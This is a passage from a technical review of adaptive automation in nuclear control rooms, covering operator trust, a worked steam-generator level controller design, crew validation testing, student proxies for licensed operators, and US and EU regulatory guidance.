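Experiments have mostly tested confidence figures, with mixed results. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, a 2024 experiment with novices who managed uninhabited vehicles, transparency made people more accurate in using the automation, but confidence information did not. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) describes a test of AI advice on breast cancer. Participants trusted the AI less when it showed low confidence than when it showed no confidence score (p = 0.023), while high confidence did not significantly raise trust. A low score can evidently make people more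 cautious, but this is useful only if the score falls when the advice gets worse.

Nobody has yet shown that a signal of this kind helps crews in a plant emergency. In *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants*, Skraaning (2024) counts automation that works outside its design basis as a systemic failure. The Halden experiments on such failures use single operators and a compact simulator of a small reactor, partly to find and test ways of helping operators cope. Assessment of AI-based automation in nuclear plants is also at an early stage. *Socio‐Technical Risk‐Informed AI‐Driven Automation Trustworthiness Evaluation (ST‐RATE)* sets out a method for judging whether such automation deserves trust, but only as a concept.

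### A worked design for steam generator level

The four remedies could work together when a controller manages the water level in one steam generator. It compares the steam leaving with the water entering, so it can cope with a small steam leak. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

The operator's usual screen for the steam generator shows the level and its target, the two flows side by side, and the feedwater valve's position with its normal position marked. This design follows the first two experiments by Skraaning and Jamieson, in which licensed crews benefited from seeing automation of this kind. The details of the controller's calculation are one click away, because constantly displayed explanations raised the workload of the aviators Vogl and colleagues tested.

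Once a shift, at steady power and with no alarms active, the system offers the operator ten minutes of manual control. That length comes from a study by Parasuraman and colleagues, whose participants were not professionals. The operator can postpone the offer, since the aviators did better with handovers they had agreed to. If the level moves more than five percentage points from its target, the automatic controller takes over again, because a larger error could shut down the reactor.

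Each crew practices three situations in the simulator over the year. In the first, the valve sticks and no alarm sounds. In the second, the level sensor fails, but the diagnostic software reports a fault in a working pump. Crews need both because Bahner and colleagues found that practice with missed faults does not protect people from wrong diagnoses. In the third, there is a steam leak, and the controller correctly keeps feeding water even though the level is high. No experiment supports including this situation, but without it the training would give crews only reasons to distrust the controller.

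Finally, a warning appears when the level and the water balance disagree as they do during a leak. The level also swells briefly when the turbine draws more steam, so the warning appears only if the mismatch lasts longer than a normal swell. In a large leak, the protection system would already have acted by then, so the warning is mainly useful for small leaks. This part of the design has the weakest support because the closest evidence concerns confidence scores in breast cancer diagnosis.

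The warning should show which readings disagree, without an instruction to take over. A steam-flow sensor that reads too high can produce the same pattern as a leak for a while, because the controller then feeds in too much water. The operator should leave the controller in automatic if there is a leak, but switch to manual if the sensor is wrong. The display should put steam pressure next to the warning to help the operator tell the two apart, since pressure falls in a leak and stays roughly steady when only the sensor is wrong.

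## How can such a system be tested before operators depend on it in an emergency?

Most parts of that water-level design have some evidence behind them, but nobody has tested the whole design. Engineers can test a fixed controller by putting a trained crew in a simulator, running normal operation and a range of faults, and seeing whether the crew copes. When an adaptive controller changes its share of the work, the crew's job changes too, so a crew that copes at one level of automation may fail at another, or in the minute after a change.

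### Configurations and the changes between them

A reviewer needs evidence about every configuration the system can enter and every change from one to another. After each change, the crew also has to know which tasks are theirs and which are the computer's. O'Hara and Higgins call mistakes about this "configuration awareness errors". For example, an operator might wait for the computer to shut a valve that it returned to manual control a minute ago.

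A system with n configurations has n(n − 1) possible changes between them, counting each direction separately, so the amount of testing grows quickly. Three modes give six changes, but if five tasks can each be manual or automatic, there are 2⁵ = 32 configurations and 992 possible changes, or 160 if only one task switches at a time. No crew could rehearse that many, which is a good reason to define a few configurations in advance. Engineers can still run all 160 single-task changes in software, without a crew, to check that every task is always assigned to either the operators or the automation. Crews can then rehearse the changes most likely to confuse them.

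The same change can also have different causes. An operator who asked for manual control is ready for it, but one who gets it because a sensor failed may not be. Tests should therefore put crews through the important changes with each of their causes.

### Validation with trained crews

Integrated system validation is the last big test before a new nuclear control room enters service. Trained crews work through realistic scenarios in a full-scope simulator to show that the people, procedures, displays and automation can run the plant safely together. *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (NUREG-0711; O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2012) sets out how NRC staff review an applicant's human-factors work, including this test.

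Higgins, O'Hara and Hughes, in *Safety Evaluations of Adaptive Automation*, checked the NRC's guidance line by line to see whether it covered automation that changes its level. Under NUREG-0711, test scenarios must include failures of sensors, controllers and communications, as well as work in which people monitor an important automatic system, diagnose its faults and take over from it. Higgins and colleagues judged these criteria sufficient for adaptive automation. However, a set of scenarios could meet all of them and still leave some configurations of the automation, or changes between them, untested.

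Finding a badly chosen threshold only at the final validation would be expensive. O'Hara and Higgins favour testing in phases, from early checks of the requirements through simple prototypes to the full simulator. They also see promise in a "safety case", a written argument that draws on all the evidence to show that a system is safe enough. They cite Skraaning and Strand, who want the validation team to judge the lowest scores as well as the average. For example, an average detection time of 40 seconds can look fine even though it leaves out a crew that never detected the fault.

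A small trial cannot show that failures are rare, even if every crew succeeds. If 12 crews all handle a scenario successfully, the true failure rate could still be as high as 22 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Bringing that limit down to 5 per cent would take 59 crews, all successful. The argument for safety therefore also has to rest on the design, the software tests and the earlier trials.

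### Scenarios for all four combinations

A useful set of scenarios covers normal operation and emergencies, each with working and failed automation. Suppose the water-level system can control the feedwater valve itself, propose each movement for approval, or leave the valve to the operator.

| Plant | Automation | Scenario | Successful response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Working | The crew raises power while the system passes through all three levels and back, once during a change of shift. | The level stays steady, and each operator can say who has the valve. |
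| Normal | Failed | The system stops moving the valve, but the display still shows automatic control. | The crew notices the drifting level and takes over. |
| Emergency | Working | A steam pipe leaks and the water level rises. The controller correctly keeps feeding water. | The crew leaves the controller in automatic and deals with the leak. |
| Emergency | Failed | The same pipe leaks, but a steam-flow sensor reads too low, so the controller cuts the feedwater. | The crew takes over the valve and restores the flow. |

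The two emergencies should look alike at first. A crew that always takes control would pass the last scenario and fail the one before it, and a crew that never takes control would do the reverse. Testing only the failure would reward crews for always taking control.

Each test emergency also needs versions in which the level of automation changes partway through. In one, the system returns control of the valve to the crew at a scram. In another, the system loses the measurement that triggers its help when the crew is busiest, as could happen with CODA if a body sensor slipped.

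Since an unexpected failure can surprise a crew only once, different crews should meet different failures first. A validation team could also test whether trust carries over. All crews would spend the same number of hours on routine work with the system, but it would work perfectly for half of them and make occasional small mistakes for the rest. Every crew would then face both versions of the leak. If the perfect record makes crews too trusting, those who saw it should be slower to take over from the failed controller. With a dozen crews, the test would detect only a large difference.

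### What to measure

Detection time is the interval between the first evidence on a display and the crew's first sign of having noticed it. Timing the official report instead can penalise good practice. In a study for the NRC, former operators waited 30 to 45 seconds after a gauge crossed its limit before reporting it, which the researchers took as a check that the reading was stable (Hughes, D'Agostino and colleagues, 2023, *Systematic Human Performance Data Collection Using Nuclear Power Plant Simulator*). Recordings of what the crew said would help distinguish cautious operators from inattentive ones.

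Task performance is harder to score when tasks shift between the operators and the computer. Under NUREG-0711, the applicant lists the main tasks for each scenario and counts any that the operators leave out as errors. But if the computer takes over a valve line-up at minute 10, leaving out a step is an error before then and correct afterwards. Higgins and colleagues found the guidance insufficient on this point. One solution is to keep a separate task list for each automation configuration and use the simulator log to determine which list applies.

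The plant's performance matters most, but O'Hara and Higgins warn that it doesn't show how the crew achieved it. A crew may keep the water level in range by luck, or with so much effort that it would fail in harder conditions. Questions about the operators' awareness can reveal this if they cover the automation as well as the plant. For example, operators could be asked whether the crew or the automation is controlling the feedwater valve, and what the system will do if the reactor scrams.

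The useful measure of reliance is the difference between the share of crews that leave the controller in automatic when it is working and the share that do so when it has failed. If 11 of 12 crews leave it in automatic in the first scenario and 4 of 12 in the second, the difference is 7 of 12, or about 58 percentage points. The difference would be zero if crews always relied on the controller or never did.

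A trust questionnaire can't replace this kind of test, because two crews may both rate their trust at 8 out of 10 when only one of them would take over from a failed controller. Ratings and behaviour can also diverge over time. The engineering students who saw an early wrong diagnosis regained their trust but kept checking more closely than the others. O'Hara and Higgins include trust in their list of measures as one part of teamwork, alongside workload, awareness and task performance. Trust ratings are most useful for explaining a result, such as whether a crew left a failed controller running because they trusted it or because they were too busy to look.

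### Can students stand in for operators?

Licensed crews are scarce and expensive, so the NRC has studied how far students can replace them in tests. At its Human Performance Test Facility, run with the University of Central Florida, students learned to carry out parts of an emergency procedure for a complete loss of alternating-current power. They used simplified control panels to check the state of equipment, open and shut valves, and watch gauges for changes. An experimenter played the senior operator who gave the orders.

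Hughes and colleagues compared the students with a small group of former operators. On a 100-point scale, the students' average workload was between 30 and 40, depending on the conditions. The former operators averaged 38 for watching gauges, 24 for checking equipment and 25 for operating valves. Both groups found watching the gauges most demanding. This agreement is encouraging, but the former operators spent about 25 minutes on the gauge task and less than five on each of the others, so almost anyone might have found it the hardest.

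The former operators also did poorly at the task, missing 44 or 59 per cent of the gauge changes depending on their role in the crew. They had to press a label for each of 240 changes, or about one every five seconds, which they would never have to do in a real control room. Student employees who had practised in 30 sessions performed best. Former operators from other types of reactor had the most trouble learning the scenario, and made errors over indicator colours and the direction of switches. Experience of one plant can evidently interfere with work at another, so licensed crews need plenty of practice with a new system before a validation is informative.

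Hughes, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Operator Workload and Performance Between Digitized and Analog Simulated Environments*, tested 48 former operators, 30 in a full-scale simulator with conventional panels and 18 on touchscreens. Workload followed broadly similar patterns in both. But the two simulators represented different plants with different procedures, and the only aspect of performance the researchers could score was how well people communicated. The study supports using cheaper simulators for some questions, but it did not compare operators with students.

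*Evolution of Workload Demands of the Control Room With Plant Technology* (Lin, Matthews and colleagues, 2023) compares results for 30 expert operators on conventional panels with those for 71 students on touchscreens. Overall workload was similar, at 28 for operators and 31 for students, but the students' frustration was almost twice as high, at 34 against 18. Another 44 students used computerised procedures with automation that either waited for their consent or went ahead unless they objected. The second version, which was more automated, did not reduce their workload. No operators took part in that experiment, so it can't show whether students and operators respond alike to a change in the level of automation.

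*Novices as models of expert operators* concludes that students can help identify safety concerns related to workload. That is reasonable for simple steps that anyone can learn in an afternoon. But the facility deliberately left out tasks that depend on deep knowledge of the plant. In scenarios that did depend on it, the Halden researchers found that operators' trust was linked to how they judged their own performance.

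Findings about attitudes may transfer from students to operators less well than findings about workload. Dickerson, Hildebrandt and colleagues (2024), in *Technology Affinity in the Nuclear Domain*, asked 36 students and 24 control-room operators how much they liked to engage with technical systems. On a scale from 1 to 6, operators averaged 4.6 when they thought about their work, and students 3.2 when they thought about university. A gap this wide is a reason to be careful with students' trust ratings, although liking technology is not the same as trusting it. Students are most useful early in testing, for finding a confusing message or a threshold that triggers switching too often. Testing whether a crew will rely on the system appropriately in an emergency requires people who run plants.

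### US guidance

For US reactors, binding requirements appear only in laws, NRC regulations, licences and orders. NUREG-0711 and its companion NUREG-0700 are guidance that NRC staff use to judge whether a design meets the regulations, and licence applicants can propose other methods. The two research letters on adaptive automation, by O'Hara and Higgins and by Higgins and colleagues, carry notices that they are not regulatory guidance, although NRC offices may take their information into account.

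NUREG-0700 covers the finished displays and controls. O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues (2026), in *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines*, published its fourth revision in January 2026, and the automation section is not among those they list as updated. In the previous revision, that section had five guidelines on adaptive automation:

- Designers should define the roles of people and machines in advance.
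- Operators should have controls for changing the automation.
- If the automation can change without a request, operators should get notice in time to override it.
- The system should identify what triggered such a change and what is now different.
- It should confirm that the change has happened.

These guidelines would prevent many configuration awareness errors, but Higgins and colleagues found large gaps. The guidelines don't cover how many configurations a system may have, which triggers suit which tasks, or how to set invoking thresholds, and they set no minimum time between changes. Operators should get time to override a change, but no guideline covers the controls for doing so.

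The guideline on advance notice is a poor fit for abnormal operation. If a scram makes the system switch to manual, operators get no warning before the scram itself. A designer could meet the guideline's purpose by training crews to expect the change, but a reviewer would have to decide whether that was enough. An appendix to the 2020 revision also overstates the evidence. It presents better awareness and better recovery from failures as established effects of adaptive automation, but the research on recovery is limited.

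The NRC's *Development of Scalable Human Factors Engineering Review Plans* (March 2026), interim guidance for reviewing new types of reactor, repeats that existing documents do not adequately cover configurations and triggers. It directs reviewers to examine how an applicant would manage degraded conditions and failures of autonomous systems, and what people would have to do. It also describes a related binding rule that if a reactor follows the grid's demand automatically, a protection system, a control system or a licensed operator must be able to refuse that demand immediately.

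O'Hara and Higgins cite a Federal Aviation Administration design standard for US air traffic control. It recommends that adaptive automation help most when workload is highest, and that it never start unexpectedly or when the user may not want it. A designer may be unable to satisfy both recommendations for a sudden emergency.

### European rules

In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, which is non-binding guidance, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes two kinds of teamwork between people and AI. In cooperation, the AI helps a person reach their own goal, under a division of tasks fixed in advance. In collaboration, the two pursue a shared goal and can change the division of tasks as they work, which requires shared awareness of the situation and much more communication. CODA has features of both, since its designers fixed the modes in advance but tasks change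 hands during the work. The distinction does not settle how often tasks may change hands, or what should happen to the arrangement when an emergency begins.

The EU's AI Act covers only part of this field. Its high-risk category includes AI used as a safety component in supplying electricity, gas, water or heating. Automation that follows only rules written by people, such as a switch to manual at every scram, generally falls outside the Act's definition of AI. For aviation and railway products, the Act mostly works through those sectors' own laws. Under the text adopted in 2024, most high-risk requirements would apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing that date to 2 December 2027 at the latest for the category that includes energy supply, so a plant owner should check the current consolidated text before relying on either date.

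Article 14 of the Act, on human oversight, requires that the people in charge of a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, detect anomalies, stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it, and override its output. The article does not mention changes in the level of automation, so a system could meet its wording at each level and still confuse operators when it moves between them. The article also requires a way to interrupt the system and bring it to a halt in a safe state. This suits a start-up sequence better than a water-level controller, because stopping the controller would leave the operator with a water level that is still changing.
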